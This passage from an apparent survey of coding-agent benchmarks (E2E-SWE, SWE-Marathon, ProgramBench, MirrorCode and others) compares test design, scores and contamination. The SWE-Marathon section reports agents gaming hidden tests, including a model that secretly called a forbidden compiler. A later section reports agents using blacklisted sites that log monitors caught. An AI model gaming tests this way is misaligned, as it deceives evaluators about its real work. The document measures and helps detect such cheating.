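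A contest is also a poor test of whether the original paper was right. An agent could beat a number that the paper's authors had miscalculated, most easily if the error understated the original method's performance. Rerunning the code, as Schwartz and colleagues did, is a better way to find such mistakes.

Win rates from different projects are hard to compare because they depend on which papers the designers choose and how they define success. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, report that a research agent from Google improved on the best human result in 86 of 107 problems from recent papers, by 25.2% on average. Models did much worse when Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to find a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from the paper's technique, despite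 using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. These early results cover only one paper, but the test was harder in one respect, because the agents could not have learned the technique in training.

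## Building a repository from a written specification

In FrontierCS 2, the rest of the repository still calls the functions that the designers deleted, so the agent can see what to name them. An agent that starts with an empty folder and a written specification has no existing code to check, so the specification has to name everything the hidden tests will call, ideally without revealing how the original developers organised their code.

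### The interface problem

A program's interface is the set of names and formats through which people and other software use it. Suppose a task is to write a small command-line tool called wordtop, and this is the specification:

> The command "wordtop FILE --limit N" prints the N most common words in FILE, one per line, most common first. Each line contains the word in lower case, a space, and the number of times it occurs. Capital letters make no difference to the count.

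The file sample.txt contains "The cat saw the dog and the dog ran". Two of the hidden tests might look like this:

```
# Test A
output = run("wordtop sample.txt --limit 2")
assert output == "the 3\ndog 2\n"

# Test B
from wordtop.counter import count_words
assert count_words("the dog the") == {"the": 2, "dog": 1}
```

Each "assert" line gives a condition that must be true for the test to pass, and "\n" stands for a line break. Test A is fair because the specification gives both the command and the output format. Test B requires a function called count_words in a file called counter, because the original project happened to have one. An agent that put the whole program in a single file, or wrote it in another language, would fail Test B even if its tool worked correctly.

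The designers could make Test B fair by adding count_words to the specification, but that would make one of the agent's design decisions for it. Test A also becomes unfair if the limit changes to 3, because four words tie for third place. The original tool might print "cat", which appears first in the file, while the agent's tool prints "and", which comes first in the alphabet. The specification allows either, so the designers must add a rule for ties or accept any of the four words.

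The problem remains when a benchmark reuses the original project's tests. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers write such tests to maintain one particular codebase. The tests may therefore call private helper functions that a correct new version doesn't need.

### DevBench and Commit0

Two benchmarks from 2024 largely avoided the interface problem by giving the model more to start with. DevBench uses 22 repositories in several languages and splits the work into design, environment setup, coding and testing. The model starts each stage with correct material, whatever it produced in the stage before. The results show which stages a model is weak at, but not whether it could complete a project from its own design.

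Commit0 starts from 54 Python libraries. Its designers removed the code inside the functions and classes but kept their names, inputs and descriptions. In the wordtop example, the agent would receive the counter file with an empty count_words function, so Test B would be fair. Agents can also run tests and read the results while they work. Because the original developers already chose the architecture, Commit0 does not test whether an agent can design one.

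NL2Repo-Bench, from 2025, has 104 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder, with no skeleton code, and must write a complete Python repository. The graders then run the original project's tests, so the agent's code must match the interfaces those tests use.

### E2E-SWE: writing the tests first

For each of the 186 tasks in E2E-SWE, a software engineer working with a language model wrote the hidden tests and then the specification. Each task is based on a real GitHub project (median 7,360 lines of code), but the tests are new and use only public interfaces. The specification and tests must cover the same behavior, except that the specification can omit standard conventions. If a test depended on a choice the specification left open, like the tie in wordtop, the researchers either specified the choice or made the test accept any reasonable answer.

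Language-model reviewers then checked each task over several rounds. One looked for missing or trivial tests by comparing the tests with the original project, without seeing the specification. Another compared the tests with the specification without seeing the original project, so it could not use the source code to fill gaps in the specification. The researchers also ran agents on the tasks, and a reviewer decided whether each failed test was the agent's mistake or a fault in the task. This step can find faults that nobody notices by reading. But if the reviewer wrongly attributes a failure to the task, the repair may make the task too easy.

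The agent has four hours and no internet access. It must also write an installation script, which the graders run in a fresh container before the hidden tests. The tasks cover 11 programming languages, though more than half are in Python. Ding and colleagues ran 13 models four times each on E2E-SWE, and once each on NL2Repo-Bench with the same scaffold:

| Model | E2E-SWE, pass@1 | NL2Repo-Bench, pass@1 |
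|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 9.6% |
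| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

To estimate how many E2E-SWE failures were still caused by faulty tasks, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to a flaw in the task. Ignoring those tests would have turned 16 failures (2.2% of all attempts) into successes. Opus 5 was one of the four models, so it was partly judging its own work. But even if the true rate were several times higher, faulty tasks would not explain the 56-point gap between the best and worst models.

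Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved more tasks with each increase in reasoning effort from low to extra-high, but Opus 4.8 did not improve further at the maximum setting. Taking more turns did not guarantee success. Opus 4.6 took more than three times as many turns as GPT-5.6 Sol but solved about a third as many tasks. Most models did their longest stretch of reasoning near the start, probably because they had the full specification and no existing code to explore.

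### Zero2Repo: requirements and an interface contract

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits the specification into a requirements document, which describes what the software should do, and an interface contract, which fixes the names, inputs, return types and errors that the tests rely on.

In one task, the agent writes a parser for TOML, a format for settings files. The requirements let users supply their own function for converting decimal numbers, but whole numbers must not pass through it. The contract gives the exact function signature, `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`, and leaves the implementation to the agent. One hidden test supplies `Decimal`, a Python type that stores decimal fractions exactly, and checks that 0.1 comes back without a rounding error.

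Language models drafted the documents and tests from 17 open-source projects, nine of them in Python and the others in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. For each set of tests, the researchers then checked that an adapted copy of the original project passed every test and that deliberately wrong solutions failed. The wrong solutions included an empty folder, a working program with an added fault, and a program that used a forbidden shortcut. The reviews found problems including a status-code rule that no test enforced and a set of programming tools that already contained the software the agent was supposed to write.

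Each agent has two hours per task and submits its work by writing a file that contains a fixed phrase. It earns credit for a task only if every hidden test passes. The table shows how many of the 17 tasks each agent solved, with one attempt per task.

| Model | In OpenCode | In another scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 15 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 11 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 (Claude Code) |
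| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | 9 (Codex) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 8 (Cursor) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | – |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 6 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 | – |
| Hy4 Preview | 4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | – |
| Step 5 Preview | 1 | – |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 1 | – |

Four models ran in two scaffolds, and for three of them the results differed by three tasks between scaffolds. With only one attempt per task, some of that difference could be chance.

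Most of the failed submissions came close to passing. Agents failed 172 of 306 attempts, and the graders ran the full set of tests on 121 of these. In 95 of the 121, the program passed at least 90% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed the YAML parser task by two tests out of 507. It failed only one other task, a set of navigation filters in C, which no agent completed.

The other 51 failures had no full set of test results. In 28 of them the agent ran out of time, and in 19 it stopped without submitting anything. Qwen3.8 Max passed all six tasks it submitted, but ran out of time on ten others and submitted nothing for the remaining one. Its score of 6 out of 17 therefore reflects its speed more than the quality of its finished programs.

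### RepoGenesis: small web services

The interface problem is easier to manage for web services, because tests can send requests over a network without depending on how the code is organized. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build microservices, which are small programs that other programs use over a network. The specification is a README that lists each web address the service must answer, with its inputs and outputs. The test set has 30 projects, 22 in Python and eight in Java, whose original versions range from 100 to about 2,400 lines of code.

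Six projects come from GitHub. For the other 24, people wrote the requirements and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tests under their supervision. Three language models scored each test out of ten, and a human researcher stepped in when two scores differed by more than three points. Tests with low scores were rewritten up to five times. The reviewers' first scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Clearer criteria raised alpha to 0.69.

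The limits on agents' work varied by scaffold. MetaGPT, for example, had five rounds and MS-Agent up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave these results:

| Scaffold | Python, pass@1 | Java, pass@1 | Python services that started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 23.67% | 21.45% | 95.45% |
| Cursor | 22.15% | 20.10% | 68.18% |
| Antigravity | 19.17% | 17.82% | 13.64% |
| Qwen-Agent | 12.65% | 7.80% | 17.00% |
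| MS-Agent | 9.50% | 5.95% | 12.00% |
| MetaGPT | 2.85% | 2.10% | 13.00% |
| DeepCode | 1.95% | 0.85% | 16.50% |

These pass@1 scores do not fit Peng and colleagues' definition, which counts a project only if it passes every test. Eight Java projects run five times each make 40 attempts, so every Java score should be a multiple of 2.5%, but 21.45% is not. Antigravity's Python score is also higher than the share of its Python services that started, which should be impossible because a service that does not start cannot pass its tests. The scores may still roughly rank the scaffolds, but they are not a reliable measure of how often projects pass every test.

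With MetaGPT, Claude wrote code for 73% of the web addresses that the Python projects required, but only 13% of the services started. Of 277 failures across all systems, half came from files that did not fit together, for example because they used different data formats. Poor overall structure caused about a quarter, and missing or incompatible software packages caused another quarter. Package problems caused 45% of the Java failures but only 11% of the Python ones. All of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

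### SWE-Marathon: a chat application and a C compiler

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest projects. The benchmark contains 20 tasks, each of which would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight tasks involve rebuilding or extending existing software, five involve building versions of well-known products, and the rest cover machine learning and optimisation. Each task has a human-written solution that passes the tests. The researchers also instructed agents to cheat, then closed the loopholes they found.

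In one task, the agent builds a chat application similar to Slack. Three servers share the same data, and the messages in each channel must have consecutive numbers even when people post through different servers at once. If one server crashes, the other two must keep working. The hidden tests include 129 checks of the servers' responses, 11 checks that use an older chat protocol and three crash tests. A separate AI agent then opens the application in a browser and tries to sign up, find a channel and post a message. One submission passed the other checks but left users stuck behind the registration window.

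Another task is to write a C compiler in the Rust programming language. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agent may use gcc, an established compiler, to assemble and link programs, but not to compile the C code. The graders compile about 900 test programs with the agent's compiler and compare their behaviour with that of the versions gcc compiles. The agent can see about 780 of the test programs while it works. Claude Opus 4.7 once submitted a compiler that failed two of these, and the attempt scored zero.

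In a recorded conference talk, AI Engineer's *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Desai describes the challenge as staying coherent over a billion-token budget. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The actual limits are between two and ten hours per task, and attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average and 877 million at most. Only about 0.5% of these were new text from the model. The rest came mainly from sending the conversation back to the model at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. After 1,000 turns the conversation is a million tokens long, but the model has read

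1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 500 million tokens

in total. (Scaffolds often shorten long conversations, which lowers the figure.)

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, and none solved more than 30%. In the talk, which reports on a slightly larger set of attempts, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, scored 26%, and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 12%. Attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. Among attempts at the same task, the 20% that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the 20% that used the most.

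The researchers classified 526 failures on ten of the tasks. In 42% the agent submitted code that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% involved cheating, 8% came from stopping too early and 4% from inadequate testing. In 99.6% of the failures, the agent's own checks had some gap, so better testing might have revealed the fault before submission.

Of the 1,300 attempts, 10.2% ended with a submission designed to get around the tests. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one example from the talk, a Gemini model wrote a Rust program that produced correct output by secretly calling gcc. A check for forbidden programs caught it. None of the cheating the researchers identified earned credit, but they could only identify cheating that left traces.

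Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, built 12 more product tasks, based on software such as Calendly, Shopify and Notion. Their score is the average share of checks passed, with equal weight for automatic tests and an AI agent's use of the product in a browser. Eight models tried each task three times in the same scaffold:

| Model | Automatic tests passed | Browser checks passed | Average |
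|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 67% | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 17% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 20% | 27% |

Most applications handled logins well but failed at the product's main purpose. In 22 of 24 attempts at the Shopify task, two customers could buy the last item in stock at the same time. In 16 of 24 attempts at the Calendly task, two people could book the same slot, and 18 offered appointments in the hour skipped when clocks go forward in spring. So an application can pass most of its checks and still be unusable for a real business.

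### Why the scores differ so much

All these benchmarks set out to measure whether an agent can build a complete project, but the same model can get very different scores on them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 12.5% | 13.5% | Tasks solved completely |
| SWE-Marathon | 12% | 26% | Tasks solved completely |
| E2E-SWE | 46.1% | 51.9% | Tasks solved completely |
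| SWE-Marathon-Ext | 73% | 65% | Average share of checks passed |

The completeness of the specification probably explains much of the gap between scores on NL2Repo-Bench and E2E-SWE. Ding and colleagues used the same models, scaffold and reasoning settings for both, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.2% on E2E-SWE and only 7.7% on NL2Repo-Bench. Project size cannot be the reason, because the NL2Repo-Bench projects are smaller, with a median of between 1,500 and 4,000 lines. They suggest that missing requirements and overly strict tests make many NL2Repo-Bench tasks effectively impossible. The original projects' tests may also check more behaviour. However, a complete specification makes a benchmark narrower, because the agent does not have to find out what the software should do, whereas in ProgramBench it does.

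Size matters when other conditions are similar. GPT-5.1 with Qwen-Agent scored 25% on the easy Python projects in RepoGenesis and 5% on the hard ones. Size also helps explain SWE-Marathon's low scores. One of its tasks is to rebuild Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The reference version has about 216,000 lines, roughly 30 times the size of the median project behind E2E-SWE.

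Rules that require every test to pass also lower scores, especially when there are many tests. The median E2E-SWE task has 38 tests, while Zero2Repo tasks have between 80 and 585, and one SWE-Marathon task has 68,186. In Zero2Repo, 44% of all attempts succeeded under the strict rule, and 75% would have succeeded if passing 90% of the tests had been enough.

Time limits affect slow agents most. Agents had two hours per task in Zero2Repo. GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged about 15 minutes, while Qwen3.8 Max averaged more than an hour and a half and often ran out of time. A longer limit would probably raise Qwen's score and leave Astra's unchanged, so the ranking of the agents depends partly on the time limit.

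## Rebuilding a program from its observed behaviour

A written specification has to cover every detail that the hidden tests check. The one for wordtop didn't define which word to print when four words tied for third place. An agent that can run the original wordtop doesn't need a written rule, because it can try the command on sample.txt with a limit of 3 and see that the third line is "cat 1". That rules out alphabetical order, which would have put "and" on that line. The agent could then try a second file to check whether tied words are printed in the order they occur in the text.

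Test B, which called a function named count_words, is also unnecessary. The grader can compare two programs by running them, so the agent can name its functions anything, put everything in one file or use another programming language.

In this design the reference program is the specification. Running it once on any input shows the correct output, including the effects of any bugs, which the copy has to reproduce. But if wordtop had an undocumented option, the agent could finish without knowing it existed.

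The agent also must not read the compiled file, because tools called decompilers can turn a compiled program back into something like source code. ProgramBench and MirrorCode both give the agent execute-only access, which lets it run the file but not read it.

### How a program becomes a ProgramBench task

ProgramBench has 200 programs from open-source projects, almost all of them in Rust, Go, C or C++. The simplest include a clock for the terminal, and the hardest include the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest 2.7 million.

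Yang and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to prepare the tasks:

1. The agent compiles the project and records the commands that worked.
2. It explores the program, its source code and any existing tests, then writes new tests that run the program and check what comes out.
3. It removes the source code and keeps only the documentation for users.
4. The pipeline copies the compiled program and the documentation into a fresh container, so that no leftovers from compiling give away the code.

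This produced 248,853 tests. The agent wrote about 80% of them and took the rest from the projects' own test suites. One test for DuckDB, a database program, creates a small file in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200. It loads the file, selects the names with a value above 150, and passes if the output contains "Bob" but not "Alice". The test would work on any database program that accepts the same commands, however it stores its tables.

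Some tests need images, audio or files in unusual formats. The agent attempting the task gets those input files, because it might not be able to make them itself, but it doesn't get the tests or the expected results. It has to write its own examples of common text formats, such as PHP scripts.

### Coverage and weak checks

Line coverage is the share of a program's source lines that run at least once during testing. The test-writing agent measured it while working and wrote more tests for lines that had not yet run. In a sample of 100 programs, the finished tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

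Many of those projects only have tests for individual functions, so Yang and colleagues also looked at 12 projects whose developers test the program as a whole. ProgramBench's tests averaged 62.2% coverage on these projects, and the developers' tests averaged 66.1%. ProgramBench's tests trailed by more than ten percentage points on four of the 12, including FFmpeg, where they covered 46.7% of lines. An agent could therefore pass every FFmpeg test without rebuilding the more than half of its code that the tests never run.

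Coverage also doesn't show whether a test would fail if the result were wrong. For example, a test that requests the help text and checks only that the program exits normally will run the help code, but a program that prints nothing would also pass. The researchers therefore built a checker to flag weak tests, which are those that examine only the exit code, accept either of two answers, or search the output for a string shorter than 15 characters. The test-writing agent then had to revise the flagged tests.

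To see whether this helped, Yang and colleagues graded a dummy program that did nothing useful. It passed 18.5% of the tests on average without the checker and 3.7% with it. They deleted the tests it still passed. On a shared set of tasks, four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

Some weak tests probably remain. The DuckDB test searches for a three-letter name, which breaks the checker's rule on short strings, and the final filter removed only tests that the dummy program passed or that the original program failed at least once. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy could resolve a task while running far more slowly than the original.

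### No complete program from nine models

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published results for nine models, with one attempt per program. They used mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets the model run commands and adds very little else. No model resolved any task.

| Model | Almost resolved | Average share of tests passed | Calls to the model per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 51.2% | 93 | $3.81 |
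| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 52.0% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 48.5% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 38.3% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 36.6% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32.4% | 89 | $0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 30.0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% | 16.9% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 15.9% | 15 | $0.03 |

Opus 4.7's 3.0% corresponds to six of the 200 programs. The three best models passed about half of the tests on average, so a model can score zero for complete success and still write a good deal of working code. Results for individual programs varied widely. The median attempt passed 32% of the tests, about 18% of attempts passed fewer than 5%, and fewer than 5% of attempts passed more than 90%.

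Larger programs were harder. Yang and colleagues estimate difficulty from a program's size and the number of outside libraries it uses:

difficulty = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + libraries) − 2

The difficulty score is limited to between 0 and 10, and a ten-fold increase in code adds one point. The small program pingu, with 212 lines and three libraries, scores 2.33 + 0.60 − 2 = 0.93. Programs below 2 count as easy and those at 4 or above as hard. Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of the tests on the 28 easy programs, 52.1% on the 143 medium ones and 25.0% on the 29 hard ones.

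### Short programs in a few files

Because ProgramBench leaves the design to the agent, Yang and colleagues could compare the agents' designs with those of the original developers. They used only the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that each agent's program did roughly the same job as the original.

The agents wrote monolithic code, meaning that most of a program sat in one file or a handful of files. The median copy had three code files and the median original had 15. The copies were also much shorter, with a median of 1,173 lines against 3,068. They had far fewer functions, and each function was somewhat longer:

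| Model | Functions in the original | Functions in the copy | Average length in the original | Average length in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 lines | 29 lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 lines | 35 lines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 lines | 42 lines |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 lines | 26 lines |

The originals differ between rows because each model passed the 75% mark on different programs.

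The choice of language explains part of the difference in length. Agents chose Python in 36% of all attempts, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust for the same job. Some copies are also short because they lack features, since a copy could fail a quarter of the tests and still enter the comparison. An agent also has little reason to divide its code into modules when nobody will maintain it and the tests don't measure structure. The finding therefore describes what models do by default and doesn't show that they would fail to produce a modular program if asked.

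How the agents worked may matter more for the scores. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed a file after creating it, so it could not have fixed many of the differences that testing reveals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs gradually and made an average of 18.3 changes to existing files. The four models that Yang and colleagues studied in detail each spent 23% to 34% of their steps trying out the reference program. The Claude models kept returning to it as they wrote, while GPT 5.4 did almost all its work in the first 30 steps.

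### MirrorCode: example tests and exact output

MirrorCode uses the same basic design but has fewer programs and gives the agent much more help. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. Epoch AI sorts them into Small, Medium and Large groups. The agent gets the program, its documentation and a set of example tests. Each task also specifies the programming language for the copy.

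The tests come from the original projects, real-world data and language models. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, of which 34% on average are hidden from the agent. A tool in the scaffold runs the agent's current code against the visible tests and reports the result without ending the attempt, so the agent can fix a failure and try again.

A task in MirrorCode counts as solved only if the copy passes every test. To pass a test, the copy must print exactly the same text as the original, in its normal output and in its error messages, so one extra space is enough to fail. The DuckDB test from ProgramBench is much less strict, because it checks only that one name is present and another is absent.

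Long attempts can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so MirrorCode's scaffold condenses the earlier conversation to let the agent continue. In the longest case Epoch AI describes, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

### The gotree case

MirrorCode's best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for reading and editing phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. Gotree has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The researchers think the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

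The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. If the share of hidden tests was close to the benchmark's average, the agent never saw about 680 of those tests. The one failure was an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates attached to a tree. No agent has therefore solved gotree under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect. The result was also repeatable. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as saying that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several languages, for between $100 and $400.

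At 16,000 lines, gotree is almost twice as long as the median program in ProgramBench, where the same model completed no programs, so length alone can't explain the difference in results. Its structure may have helped, because an agent can finish and check one command before starting the next. An agent has fewer chances to work this way on a program of the same length whose parts all depend on each other, such as an interpreter.

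Line counts can also overstate a target's size. Clark lists qsv_select, which selects and reorders columns in a table, at 87,000 lines. That job needs far fewer, so the figure probably covers the whole project that the command belongs to.

### Why the first results looked so different

Epoch AI and METR published preliminary MirrorCode results in April 2026 as "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Less than a month later, ProgramBench was released, and every model scored zero on it. Results from the full MirrorCode release in June again looked encouraging. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

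The two benchmarks gave agents very different conditions:

| | ProgramBench, May 2026 | MirrorCode, paper | MirrorCode, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 | 15 (Medium and Large) |
| Time limit | 6 hours | None | 7 days |
| Other limit | 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, except on Large programs | 10 billion tokens |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About 66% | About 66% |
| Language of the copy | Agent's choice | Up to six, set by the task | Two, set by the task |

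Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench and $251 on gotree, about 66 times as much. The gotree attempt took 14 hours, more than twice ProgramBench's time limit.

Yang and colleagues argue that their limits didn't hold the models back, because the agents chose to submit in 98.1% of attempts. Only Opus 4.6 ran out of time more than occasionally, in 29 of its 200 attempts. An attempt's cost was also only weakly correlated with its share of tests passed (0.21), accounting for about 4% of the variation. But these agents stopped when they thought they were done, so the figures don't show what they would have achieved if something had kept them working.

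GPT 5.4 stopped early, averaging 16 model calls per task although the scaffold allowed 1,000 steps. A longer time limit would not have helped, because it lacked a reason to continue. MirrorCode's visible tests probably make a large difference here, since 40 failing tests show an agent that its program is unfinished and where to look. In ProgramBench the agent has to devise its own comparisons, and if it devises too few, a poor copy can look complete.

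A reader's comment on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post about the benchmark, reports that Opus 4.7 passed 2.9% of the tests on one task, while the weaker Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5%. A single basic fault could explain Opus 4.7's low score, and one run of visible tests would have revealed such a fault.

**Choice of programs.** MirrorCode's developers hand-picked four programs for its preliminary version, choosing ones that they thought an engineer could rebuild under similar conditions and looking for documentation that came close to a full specification. Yang and colleagues rejected this approach because they found it too subjective to decide which behaviour matters. The eighth decimal place may be an accident in a calculator's output but essential in a program that plots a satellite's path. They therefore treat any behaviour as fair to test if it is visible and the same on every run.

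*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that this allows tests of behaviour that nobody could reasonably find. The agent that wrote the tests had read the source code, unlike the agent attempting the task. The post's example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. Its tests use two undocumented commands, one for finding runs of a repeated letter and one for counting short patterns. Yang and colleagues had reported that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented command. If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case.

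The objection explains the lack of perfect scores well, since one undiscoverable command is enough to prevent one. It explains much less well why Opus 4.7 almost resolved only six programs, because a program can fail 5% of its tests and still count as almost resolved. For hidden commands to be the main cause, they would have to account for more than 5% of the tests on most tasks, and the post gives only one example.

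In another complaint under the same post, a reader pointed out that 79 tests in one task, about 10% of the total, were labelled as tests the original program had failed. The list also marks these tests as ignored. This fits the filter Yang and colleagues describe, which discards any test the original doesn't pass reliably, so the tests shouldn't affect anyone's score.

The two headlines also came from different ways of counting. Clark quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt and that four more had an attempt above 99%. Those figures use each program's best result across several models, languages and repeated tries, whereas each model in ProgramBench had one try per program. Under ProgramBench's strict rule, the celebrated copies of gotree would have counted as failures.

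These differences overlap, and the published scores don't separate their effects. Rerunning ProgramBench with some of its tests visible, first with the same limits and then with the longer ones, would test them directly. Feedback seems likely to matter most for agents like GPT 5.4 that stop after a few minutes' work, while extra time seems likely to matter most for agents like Opus 4.6 that already use most of the time they get.

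### Where MirrorCode remained hard

The Decoder reports that every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, and that no model solved any program in the Large group. But Clark quotes the paper as counting pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, among the successes. The two accounts are compatible if pkl belongs to the Medium group, or if Opus 4.7's version was near-perfect, as gotree was.

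Eight of the 25 programs had no perfect attempt, and on four of those no attempt passed more than 99% of the tests. The hardest was ruff, which finds mistakes in Python code and tidies its layout. Agents also struggled with part of giac, a mathematics package, and with mailauth, which checks whether emails are genuine. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Even the best models averaged far lower in ProgramBench, which is further evidence that the rule for perfect scores doesn't fully explain the gap between the benchmarks.

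### Scores since May 2026

ProgramBench's score stayed at zero for about a week, until Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings. One solution was in C and the other in Python, which illustrates that the tests depend little on the form of the code. At the xhigh setting, GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 on every measure.

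The models in the original paper ran at their default settings. SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 still failed at settings that use less computing. The first success, on only one program out of 200, therefore depended on both the model and how much computing it used.

A model's safeguards can also distort its score. Claude Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the rate on ProgramBench as 100%. An early ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 may therefore mostly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

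MirrorCode scores come from two settings, which makes models harder to compare. Opus 4.7 scored 56% under the paper's settings, which include ten Small programs. Epoch AI's leaderboard also counts only copies that pass every test, but it leaves out the Small programs. A model could score 56% under the paper's settings by solving all ten Small programs and only four of the other 15, which would give it 27% on those 15 alone.

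The leaderboard also allows ten times as many tokens on Medium programs, and a larger budget might have raised Opus 4.7's score on them. Comparing a newer model's leaderboard score with the 56% would therefore not show how much models have improved.

Epoch AI uses the paper's version of the benchmark to compare models over time. It estimates that the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The Decoder reports that running the same tasks cost a third as much with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.1, but three times as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.

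## Looked-up answers and memorised code

The programs that agents rebuild in ProgramBench are open source, so a complete answer to every task is already public. PaperBench has a similar problem because many machine-learning researchers publish their code. An agent can benefit from a public answer through contamination, where the model draws on benchmark tasks or answers it remembers from its training data. It can also benefit through runtime lookup, where it finds the answer during the test, either online or in a file that the designers left in the container.

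Lookup and memorisation need different remedies. Cutting off the internet prevents most lookup but does not remove code the model has memorised. Using only papers and programs that appeared after the model was trained prevents memorisation, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can still look up the answers.

The code of well-known software is especially easy for an agent to look up or recall from memory. The median ProgramBench project was 7.9 years old, so most of the models had probably seen its code in training. Copies also exist in package registries, the online libraries from which programmers install software. An agent given a compiled program can often identify the project from its help text, and an agent given a paper already has the title.

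### Searching the logs

Starace and colleagues enforced PaperBench's blacklists with a monitor that searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses, and people reviewed what it found. Agents had used a forbidden site in 10 of 646 attempts (1.5%), and the researchers disqualified those attempts.

The true rate could be higher, because the monitor could not detect copies of the code at unlisted addresses. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and many stopped work early, which gave them less time to search.

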